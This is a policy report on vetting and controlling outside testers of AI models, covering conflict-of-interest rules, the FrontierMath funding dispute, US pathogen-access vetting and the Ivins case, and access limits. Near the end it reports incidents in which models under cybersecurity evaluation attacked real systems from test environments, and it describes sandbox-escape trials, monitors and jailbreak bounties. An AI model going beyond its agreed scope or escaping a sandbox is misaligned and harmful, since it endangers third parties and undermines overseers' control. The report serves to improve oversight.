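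The stricter treatment of private companies suits AI, because a small stake in a start-up has no market price and may become very valuable. Besides payments and shares, a tester's form should cover unpaid advisory roles, job offers under discussion, grants, free use of models, products the tester sells, and open bets. The funder Open Philanthropy includes bets on the prediction market PredictIt in its rules on staff investments. It also keeps a list of companies whose shares its staff may not trade, but exempts index funds.

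Looking back twelve months is reasonable for payments but too short for employment. A tester who left a rival's safety team 18 months ago may still know its plans and hold its shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that former employees of private companies can find it hard to sell shares at short notice. A developer could ask about the past three years of employment and all shares the tester now holds. It should repeat the questions before each assignment and require the tester to report new ties during the work.

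At the research institute SRI, an ethics officer reviews each declaration and decides what conditions to impose. An AI developer also needs someone other than the recruiter to do this, because the recruiter has places to fill and may not know of a substitute for a candidate with a conflict. Even an independent reviewer inside the company is a poor judge of ties that favour the company. The developer can decide whether a tie endangers its secrets, but readers of the test results need to know about ties that could have biased the results. The reviewer should therefore see the whole declaration, and the published report should disclose those ties.

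MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states that a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, and that researchers can often keep the interest and still do the research under agreed conditions. This approach is sensible as well as kind, because people are more likely to declare a tie if doing so isn't treated as admitting wrongdoing.

The lightest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it and carry on, which would be enough for an academic who once gave a paid lecture at a rival. A reviewer can also restrict the task, for example by letting the owner of a security company test a model but not grade defences that compete with the company's own product. A tester can recuse themselves from one test and stay in the pool for others. The developer should refuse someone who has a large bet on the launch date and won't give it up, or who won't answer questions about their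 conflicts of interest.

### An expert who also advises a competitor

Suppose a developer wants a virologist to spend six weeks judging how much an unreleased model that doesn't refuse requests would help someone make a pathogen. The virologist declares that a rival developer pays them $3,000 a month for advice on biological safety tests and has given them share options. The payments total $36,000 over the past year, and neither they nor the options are trivial.

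The reviewer asks what the virologist's advice to the rival covers and whether the contract requires them to pass on useful information. The virologist writes test questions and plays no part in the rival's release decisions, and the contract does not require them to pass on such information. They could still gain from making the new model look more dangerous than the rival's.

To check for bias, the developer gives 40 of the model's 200 answers to a second virologist who has no such tie and can't see the original scores. If the adviser rates 24 of the 40 as dangerous and the second virologist rates 12, they discuss their reasons before anyone uses the results. The gap may reflect honest disagreement, so the developer should also know how much two experts without conflicts of interest usually differ.

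The developer handles the danger of exploitation differently. It withholds the launch date and the design of the safeguards, since the virologist needs neither to judge the answers. The virologist agrees not to bet on the model and to stop advising the rival on this subject until the model is public. The virologist will still remember what the model could do, but the developer can accept that if the launch will soon reveal most of it.

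A different task could change the decision. If the developer wanted someone to look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and the rival was paying the virologist to design similar ones, the virologist should not take part in that test. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent the virologist from naming the rival. The developer then can't judge the conflict, and should turn the virologist down unless the rival agrees to be named.

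### What developers ask in practice

In its 2023 call for network members, OpenAI didn't define its "no conflicts of interest" criterion or describe how applicants should declare conflicts. It told applicants that membership wouldn't restrict them from pursuing other opportunities. An applicant who advised another AI company could not have known from the call whether to apply.

By November 2025 OpenAI had published more about how it pays third-party assessors. It offers all of them payment or help with the cost of using its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, checking for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it released don't require assessors to declare other clients or investments, though the full contracts may. Its later embedded assessments do have conflict-of-interest rules, including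 cooling-off periods before someone can move between the assessor and the company.

Other companies publish less. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers generally negotiated confidential contracts with each evaluator, and that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Readers can't check for conflicts of interest if they don't know who did the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes a modest minimum, asking evaluators to flag any potential conflict when they report results.

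### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. Earlier models scored below 2%. The next month OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, Epoch AI had not publicly disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

A contractor complained in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had told some of them about funding from an AI company, but not systematically and without naming the company. Besiroglu apologised and said Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with contributors.

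Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, but the agreement had never prevented Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu had pointed to a holdout set, problems OpenAI hadn't seen, as a way to verify scores independently. According to the clarification, Epoch AI was still finalising the 50-problem set, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

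People who read the o3 result in December couldn't take OpenAI's access into account, and some mathematicians had worked on the problems without knowing who would own them. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and a sponsor can have good reasons to want a hard test. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly.

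A declaration form for individual testers would not have exposed this tie, because the conflict was the organisation's. A contract also restricted what the organisation could say about it. An evaluator can avoid this restriction by refusing any contract that lets the developer veto disclosure of the funding.

### Independence rules for evaluators

Several evaluation organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer, and prohibits payment that depends on results.

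SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, says it applies the standard by stating in each public report whether it received funding and by not letting developers exercise financial or organisational control over its work. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information from a report but can't remove unfavourable findings. By contrast, excerpts from OpenAI's contract show that it requires OpenAI's written approval before publication. An evaluator's independence therefore depends heavily on the terms it negotiates.

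METR is stricter about money. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its policy is to disclose any remaining conflict in the report. This independence is expensive because METR has to compete with the developers for the same staff, as its head, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

An evaluator that turns down a developer's money still depends on the developer if the developer controls access to the model. METR still accepts a lot of free model use from the companies and needs their cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships had influenced some smaller judgement calls and the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently.

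Brundage and colleagues propose fuller rules for formal audits. A lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the company and should disclose indirect holdings, such as shares held through a fund. Everyone else on the audit should disclose any shares they hold. They also call for cooling-off periods, public registers of ties, and a strict separation between auditing a company and selling it advice. They cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed.

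Some professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Because there are few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or that firms could earn more from other work.

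*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends choosing reviewers who sell no other services, including model evaluations, to the company under review. This would prevent an evaluator from testing a company's model for a fee and then reviewing whether the company had kept its safety promises. It would also exclude some of the people who know the company's systems best.

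Even on a fixed fee, an evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors are especially at risk of depending on the companies they test. Payment from insurers or an industry-wide levy could weaken the incentive to soften findings, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on which works. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, so they know the problem first-hand but also stand to gain from more auditing.

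### Strict bans in a small field

A ban on all ties would exclude many of the best testers. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies, and they estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on this work. Someone who has built safeguards for one developer is likely to be good at finding weaknesses in another's. A ban would also give an honest person with a small shareholding a reason not to disclose it.

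The usual reply is that the developer can include these experts if they disclose their ties and accept restrictions. Brundage and colleagues would let someone who recently worked for the audited company do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such tie. They acknowledge that the lead could be in charge in name only, while the former employee does the real work. Requiring the lead to sign the findings may help, as it has in financial auditing.

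Disclosure is much weaker without restrictions. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from assessing virology, but the result is a good reason to have a second expert check a conflicted tester's scores.

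Such checks make disclosure with restrictions a good default when the main danger is bias. They do little about exploitation, which the developer can prevent only by withholding what the tester doesn't need. Sometimes that is impossible, as when a rival's current employee would have to learn about a new model's inner workings in order to examine them. The developer should refuse that person, however able. Bans also make sense for open bets on the release and for lead assessors' direct shareholdings, because a tester can give up either without leaving the field.

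### What declarations miss

A declaration depends on the tester's honesty. A spy will conceal foreign ties, and someone planning to bet on a launch can use a friend's account. A developer might notice a burst of well-timed bets before an announcement, but it may struggle to trace them because its staff, suppliers and testers may all have known the date. A signed declaration still makes it easier to remove or sue a tester who is found to have lied.

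Honest testers can leave conflicts out of their declarations too. They may not know what their spouse has invested in, and a rival may offer them a job the week after the test. They may also have loyalties that no financial question would reveal, such as a friendship with the model's designers or a public reputation for warning that AI is dangerous.

Almost every tester also hopes to be invited back, so a reviewer would learn nothing from testers declaring it. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings because developers control their future access. A developer could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for several future models whatever the tester finds, or by letting an independent body choose the testers.

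## What biosecurity vetting offers AI testing

People who work with dangerous pathogens go through one of the few vetting systems that governments have built for civilian scientists. AI developers recruit similar experts for biological tests, probably including some of the same people. The American system has run in its present form since 2003 and publishes statistics of a kind that AI developers lack.

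### The FBI security risk assessment

The US government keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", which are pathogens and poisons that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register to keep any of them, and anyone who handles them without an escort needs government approval. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. More of those people worked at universities than at any other type of organisation.

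Approval depends on a security risk assessment by the FBI. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the official responsible for a laboratory's compliance and any non-governmental organisation that applies also need one.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes the procedure. The applicant, who must be in the United States, submits a form and fingerprints. An analyst compares the prints with American and Canadian criminal records and with defence and homeland security department files. The analyst also searches for the applicant's name in the no-fly list, in records of warrants, immigration, court cases and people barred from buying guns, and in mental health records from the defence and veterans' departments. Classified FBI files show whether any federal investigation is under way.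 The FBI sends its finding to the health or agriculture department, which grants or refuses access.

The law lists the grounds for refusal, and the analyst looks for evidence that one of them applies rather than giving an opinion of the applicant's character.

| Legal ground for refusal | People refused in 2024 | What a private AI developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 7 | Court records, where the law allows a search |
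| Being in the United States unlawfully | 7 | Whatever immigration papers the applicant supplies |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 | Test results, where testing is legal |
| A formal finding of mental incapacity or dangerousness, or commitment to a mental institution | 1 | Very little, because medical records are private |
| Being a fugitive from justice | 0 | Published wanted notices |
| Citizenship of a state that sponsors terrorism, without US permanent residence, or working for such a state | 0 | Citizenship, but not a concealed employer |
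| Dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces | 0 | Discharge papers the applicant supplies |
| Membership of a terrorist organisation, or work for one | 0 | Names on public lists |
| Reasonable suspicion, by a federal agency, of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation, or acting for a foreign power | Not in the published breakdown | Nothing |

Some of these grounds have little to do with bioterrorism. The FBI can restrict a scientist who has used marijuana in the past year, even in a state where it is legal. Reasonable suspicion is closer to what a security officer would want to know, and it requires much less proof than a conviction, but only the government can apply it.

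By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one in 180. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. From 2015 to 2023 the program refused between 10 and 30 people a year.

None of the 18 was refused for belonging to a terrorist organisation, though the count may leave out people whom an agency only suspected. The low refusal rate could mean that laboratories screen out unsuitable people first, or that the check deters them from applying. It could equally mean that very few microbiologists have criminal convictions. Renewals also lower the rate, because they mostly cover people who passed last time.

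An approval lasts three years. During that time, the FBI automatically receives a notice when police arrest an approved person or when a foreign-born scientist's details reappear in the Department of Homeland Security's fingerprint system.

### Suitability checks for the worst pathogens

In a 2010 order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the president told agencies to identify the biological agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and to consider matching protections to the danger. This group, called Tier 1, includes smallpox, Ebola, plague and anthrax. Just over half of all registered organisations have permission to hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

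For Tier 1, the employer has to judge whether each person is suitable, even if the FBI result is clean. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests how. An employer might verify degrees with the university, ask referees about honesty and conflicting loyalties, and interview the applicant. It should weigh an old offence against what the person has done since, and treat trying to hide the offence as worse than admitting it. Credit checks and drug tests are optional. For someone who will run a laboratory, the employer can also look at past grievances and how long junior staff tended to stay.

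The employer must then keep monitoring workers. Workers must have a way to report worrying behaviour or circumstances, whether their colleagues' or their own, and the employer must train them to use it. The guidance cites a "significant life changing event" as one way a legitimate scientist might become a danger. Under the guidance, workers can also opt out of Tier 1 work, for instance during a long illness, and the employer doesn't have to notify the government.

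Much of this advice lists measures an employer could take, so two laboratories can both comply while running different checks. Federal inspectors read the security plan, look at the records and interview staff. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, they check at least that a programme exists and that the laboratory has enrolled and trained the right workers. Passing an inspection is therefore no evidence that the employer can identify dangerous workers.

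Britain relies more on the police and on ministerial discretion. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, police can require a laboratory to list everyone with access to certain pathogens, with their dates of birth, addresses and nationalities. The laboratory must then wait 30 days before giving anyone else access, unless the police agree to a shorter wait, but it doesn't need explicit approval once the wait is over. A minister can bar a named person on national security grounds, and that person can appeal to a special commission. Unlike American law, the Act doesn't list disqualifying facts, so officials have more room to act on intelligence, but scientists have less idea of what would count against them.

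### The case of Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked since 1980 at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

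A federal judge later authorised a panel, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story, describes what the panel found in 2011. Ivins had a long psychiatric history that he left off the laboratory's annual medical forms. But he had given investigators the name of a psychiatrist he saw about a year before the laboratory hired him, and had signed waivers that would have let them see his records. Nobody interviewed the psychiatrist or read the records. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance and so would have kept him away from anthrax.

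The panel also blamed his colleagues for not reporting his deterioration in his last months at the laboratory, when they saw signs such as a black eye from a drunken fall. But this was more than six years after the letters, too late for a report to prevent them. The failure to follow up on the psychiatrist's name matters more, because doing so would have taken little effort and could have changed the decision before 2001.

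Like others who have studied insiders, the panel had the benefit of hindsight, and its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had also advised the FBI on the investigation. But the panel did not claim to have found a way to spot bioterrorists. None of its members believes a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

There are also doubts about the scientific evidence against Ivins. The Justice Department had traced the spores to a flask at his laboratory, but the US National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that it could not establish their origin on its own. The council found the genetic results consistent with the flask, but some of the matching mutations could have arisen independently, which investigators had not properly explored. Spores from the flask would also have needed at least one more round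 of growth before going into the letters. The council could not estimate the sender's skills, and thought the preparation could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

Alice Gast, who led the review, called the scientific evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The council did not examine the rest of the FBI's case and took no position on Ivins's guilt. Even if someone else sent the letters, the laboratory's checks missed a seriously troubled employee, but the case would then not show that better checks could have prevented the attack.

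The same investigation shows how suspicion can harm an innocent scientist. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) includes a section on ruling out Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory. Investigators had pursued him for years, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. An AI developer that bars a tester on a hunch has fewer ways than the government had to discover its mistake, and the tester has fewer ways than Hatfill had to get compensation.

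### Whether reliability programmes work

After Ivins's death, the US government asked its advisory board on research that could be misused, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether everyone with access to select agents should join a personnel reliability programme. The armed forces run such programmes for people who handle nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes can include psychological tests, polygraphs, drug tests, credit checks and continuing supervision.

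NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national personnel reliability programme. The board described the ideal candidate for laboratory work as someone with sound judgement and no terrorist ties, history of misconduct or vulnerability to coercion. It found some of these qualities extremely hard to measure objectively, and could not establish that a person who had them all would be safe. It also found little evidence that any assessment beyond the FBI check and ordinary hiring checks would identify an insider threat.

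The board's objections to particular tests also apply to AI testers. Psychological testing can detect major mental illness, but detecting malicious intent is extremely difficult, if not impossible. A credit check will find debts, but people who work with select agents range from graduate students to senior professors, and nobody has an objective way to judge their reliability from debts such as student loans. A full security clearance takes months, and many people with affairs or foreign friends would never give in to blackmail.

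NSABB also feared that a national programme would do more harm than the insiders it was meant to stop. Talented young scientists have other fields to choose from and might avoid one with intrusive rules. Research could move out of universities or the country, leaving the United States less able to develop vaccines and respond to outbreaks. The board added that strict rules might isolate the remaining researchers from their colleagues, which could make an insider attack more likely.

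NSABB predicted these drawbacks after consulting widely and holding a public meeting, but it did not count scientists who had left the field because of vetting. Its evidence for its preferred remedy, engaged leadership, also came from consultation. The people it consulted repeatedly said the best protection was supervisors who know their staff well and take security seriously. That is plausible, and cheaper than a polygraph, but the board offered no measurement showing that it prevents attacks.

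NSABB could not study the personnel side of the anthrax investigation because the government had not briefed it on that. Its conclusion is still compatible with the behavioural panel's, because NSABB asked whether a test could pick a future attacker out of thousands of scientists, while the panel asked what investigators would have found in Ivins's file. A rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would also exclude many harmless people with psychiatric histories, because any check for something rare mostly flags innocent people. It could also discourage scientists from seeking treatment.

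The government eventually required suitability programmes only for Tier 1 agents and let employers decide most of the content. It first published guidance for these programmes in October 2012. NSABB's more modest advice is probably the most useful for a developer with limited time. It recommended that employers speak to an applicant's previous employers instead of relying on letters of reference, and check public records of scientific misconduct. If Ivins's investigators had followed up the name he gave them as thoroughly, they would have learned more than from any personality test.

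### What an AI developer can copy

The American system controls places as well as people. Federal staff carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and a laboratory needs permission before it sends a select agent anywhere else. A virologist who tests an AI model may be working from home in another country, and the developer has no right to inspect that workspace.

Information is also harder to track than a pathogen, although the difference is smaller than it looks. NSABB noted that most select agents occur in nature and that a tiny sample can grow into a large stock, so counting vials offers limited protection. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024, and eight of the losses resulted from record-keeping problems. Those figures are reassuring about careless losses, but a scientist who took a few cells from a tube might leave the inventory unchanged. Copying a hazardous answer also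 leaves nothing missing, but a developer can record every prompt and answer, while a laboratory can't record everything its staff do with a culture.

The FBI's legal powers are the hardest part to reproduce. A company can't search classified files, match fingerprints against police records on its own authority, or receive a notice when an approved tester is arrested. If it adopted the statutory grounds for refusal as its own policy, it would mostly rely on public records and the applicant's honesty. It would also inherit rules, such as the one on marijuana, that have no clear connection to leaking a jailbreak. The FBI's requirement that applicants be in the United States would rule out many foreign testers even if the government opened the system to AI companies.

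A developer could instead use existing approvals. The 8,902 people with access to select agents include many of the biologists it might want, and it could ask an applicant's laboratory to confirm that their approval is current. This would be better evidence than most private background checks supply, and it would cost almost nothing. However, it would show only a clean official record, and people with approval also have laboratories where they might be able to act on a hazardous answer.

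Testing at a government laboratory relies more fully on the state's vetting. In 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint study of whether GPT-4o could help people carry out laboratory tasks. The laboratory follows federal personnel rules, so OpenAI did not have to write its own. However, government scientists are a small group with their own blind spots, and their employer may restrict what they can publish.

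Several features of the pathogen system need no legal powers at all:

- A developer can approve a tester for a particular model with particular safeguards, and give the approval an expiry date.
- It can make one named official responsible for the decision, and tell applicants in advance what would disqualify them.
- It can let rejected applicants appeal to somebody who did not make the original decision.
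- It can let testers withdraw for a while without losing their place.

The last of these would suit AI testing well. A tester going through a divorce or a financial crisis could skip a biological evaluation without having to explain why, and return for the next one. If withdrawing meant losing future work, the testers under most pressure would have the strongest reason to say nothing.

Reporting by colleagues transfers less easily to AI testing, because a freelancer working from home has no colleagues on the project. NSABB expected that even in a laboratory, junior researchers would hesitate to report a senior scientist, and it wanted them to know in advance whom to approach. It also noted that most worrying behaviour has a temporary personal cause. If a developer responds to reports of such behaviour by dismissing the people reported, colleagues will soon stop making them.

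Developers should also avoid defining their top tier too broadly. Half of registered organisations fall into Tier 1. If the same share of testing projects fell into a developer's top tier, the strictest checks would become routine and reviewers would have less time for each person.

### How developers choose biological testers

OpenAI has used bounties to recruit people to attack its biological safeguards. For a bounty in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and took new applications. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Those it accepted needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2025) opened a second bounty, for GPT-5, that August with the same admission rules.

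The company again combined a vetted list with new applications for its GPT-5.5 bounty in April 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into a continuing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI asks new applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. People who applied to the GPT-5.5 bounty don't need to apply again. The announcement doesn't mention a vetted list.

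None of these announcements explains how someone gets onto the list, who does the vetting, or how long approval lasts. They don't mention identity documents, criminal records or conflicts of interest, though OpenAI may ask about these after the initial application. They also don't explain whether OpenAI treats a microbiologist with a laboratory differently from a skilled jailbreaker with no biological training. They mainly ask for evidence of competence, such as a 150-word plan, which can show that an applicant understands jailbreaks but not what they would do with one.

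The timetable for the 2025 bounties suggests that checks on some new applicants may have been brief. OpenAI accepted applications in July until the day testing began, and in September until the day before. It could not have put a last-day applicant through anything like the FBI's assessment before testing began. But it admitted people on a rolling basis, so it could have spent longer checking late applicants and let them start after everyone else.

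A light check may be adequate for the GPT-5 bounty because the model was already public, and anyone OpenAI turned away could still have attacked it from an ordinary account. Admission mainly let participants earn the reward and share findings with the company. A malicious participant could have kept a universal jailbreak secret, but so could a malicious customer. The bounty rules are a poor guide to how OpenAI checks the specialists who receive a biological model with its safeguards removed, because those specialists get access that the public can't.

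Other developers often hire organisations to test their models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its models, and its 2025 evaluations of Claude Opus 4 drew on the consultancy Deloitte, the contractor Signature Science and SecureBio. Firms that do government biosecurity work may already employ people with security clearances. The developer still has to ask which individuals will see the model's answers, because even a reputable firm may not have vetted everyone on the project.

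### Verified access to biological AI tools

Safeguards against weapons can also block a vaccine researcher, so developers have started to verify biologists who want to use AI for research, much as they verify cybersecurity customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described a special access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. It has since offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life science research, to vetted developers through a biodefence programme, according to headlines collected in Feedbagel's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty program for red-teaming AI biosecurity safeguards*. Anthropic has exempted some trusted customers from the filters that block biological questions.

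These customers and outside testers can get access to similar capabilities, so it would make little sense to check one group closely and the other hardly at all. If anything, testers need the closer check, because the developer can verify a customer's continuing business and stated research purpose, while a tester's assignment provides nothing similar to verify.

Researchers led by Microsoft tried a different arrangement for sensitive results in a paper published in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that AI could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software would miss them. They helped suppliers fix much of the problem, then withheld the most dangerous data and code from publication. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants have to explain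 who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and how much they can get depends on how sensitive it is.

An outside custodian of this kind could review biologists once on behalf of several AI developers, so testers would not have to submit the same documents to each one. It would also have less incentive than a developer to exclude a critic. But IBBIS has no more access to police or intelligence files than a company does, and a mistaken approval would give the same person access to several developers' models.

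Verifying users can protect a tool only while someone controls access to it. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, partly for safety. They had to make that decision before release, because anyone can now download Evo 2 and run it anonymously.

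## Limiting, monitoring and ending a tester's access

Vetting will sometimes admit the wrong person, and a tester who starts out honest and careful may not stay that way. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still limit what a tester can reach, notice some of what they do, and end their access.

Suppose a virologist who works for a consultancy is about to spend six weeks questioning an unreleased model that never refuses. Nobody at the developer has met the virologist.

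### The controls RUSI lists

Hurel and colleagues list three kinds of control for every risk in their matrix except model manipulation. Technical controls work through hardware or software, procedural controls are routines people follow, and contractual controls are promises the parties can enforce.

| Risk | Technical (developer responsible) | Procedural (joint responsibility unless marked) | Contractual (joint responsibility) |
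|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; secure enclaves for weights; confidential inference; environments that block export | Access limited to the evaluation; session logs and review; rules for storing, moving and keeping transcripts; API limits; security screening of personnel | Intellectual property clauses; data destruction |
| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; differential privacy; interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns (developer alone) | Non-compete clauses; ban on logging data for distillation |
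| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning; restricted access to human-feedback training components | Coordinated disclosure; time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Third-party vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities | Reporting of dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours; legal protection for good-faith research |
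| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves; data-loss prevention tools; secure handling environments | Security training; protocols for unexpected discoveries; a standard for outside access | Incident notification; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor login; hardware keys; least privilege | Security training; monitoring for anomalies; a standard for outside access | Breach notification; joint security standards; assessment of the evaluator's security before access |
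| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular access checks; exit checklists and procedures | Expiry clauses; termination procedures; a search for dormant accounts |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can recover individual records from a dataset. Least privilege means giving each person no more access than their job requires.

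The contract has to divide the joint responsibilities further. For instance, the consultancy can inspect how the virologist stores notes but can't read logs on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues don't specify what personnel screening and third-party vetting should contain, so a developer can't tell from the table how much checking the other controls depend on.

### Before the first login

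The virologist's login should give access to one version of one model, with a daily limit on questions and only the tools the task needs. Someone who judges biological protocols in a chat window doesn't need to fine-tune the model or let it run code. A separate permission for each model would probably have stopped the contractor in the Mythos Preview leak. A limit of 200 questions a day, which a person typing will rarely reach, would prevent a tester from collecting answers in bulk for distillation.

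Narrow access can also hide the failures the developer most needs to know about. The virologist may see the model offer to design a DNA sequence with outside software but have no way to let it try. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests give only a preliminary picture of deception and similar behaviour. The developer can reduce this problem by naming an employee who can widen a tester's access within a day and records the reason.

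Each tester needs a personal login. If five of the consultancy's testers share one, the developer can't tell whose questions it is reading and can't block one tester without blocking all five. A hardware key makes a stolen password useless, but the developer may have to post the key abroad, and a tester who loses it and has no spare can lose days of work.

Hardware keys protect people's logins but not API keys, the long passwords that programs use to send requests to a model. Hurel and colleagues describe how attackers in 2025 stole similar credentials from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take large volumes of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Automated tests require an API key, though a virologist who types questions doesn't need one. The developer should make each key expire quickly and accept it only from the evaluator's network address.

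### The workspace

The tester's own laptop is the cheapest workspace, but malware or a careless backup could expose transcripts. A managed desktop that the tester opens through a browser can block downloads and copying, and a supervised room can also keep out phones. Watermarking, which hides a pattern in the model's wording, may help trace leaked text, though a thorough rewrite can destroy the pattern.

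Virologists work with journals, sequence databases and their own software. If the managed desktop excludes these, the evaluation will understate what an expert could do with the model. The developer can install the common references before the test begins and approve others on request. Requiring testers to work in a room at the developer's office excludes people who can't leave their jobs for six weeks. This requirement is reasonable for access to weights but excessive for most testing through a chat window.

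#### Environments that evaluators supply

Evaluation organisations often run models in their own environments. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real systems or misused real services from such environments during cybersecurity tests. The models rather than dishonest testers caused these incidents, but developers responded by asking more of evaluators.

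In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices the company had asked of every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

By default, these evaluators should run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model. They should keep API keys outside the sandbox and verify its configuration before every evaluation. Beforehand, they should also have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and with no internet access. They should confirm that each challenge is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task as designed often looks for another way to complete it.

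Every prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and phrase the limits as instructions. For example, it should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. A monitor given the agreed scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of scope. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

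In early August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It was also to cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notification. Irregular, whose misconfigured environment featured in both companies' disclosures, began writing a white paper on containment. AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access in its test, committed in its *Incident Report* (2026) to justify such access each time and to use monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they run.

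The incidents delayed honest evaluators' work, because Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of pre-release models for "several weeks", Reuters reported. Sealed environments also make tests less realistic. AISI had given models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Small evaluators will probably find the extra engineering hardest to afford. None of this applies to the virologist, who only types into the developer's chat window and so has no environment to secure.

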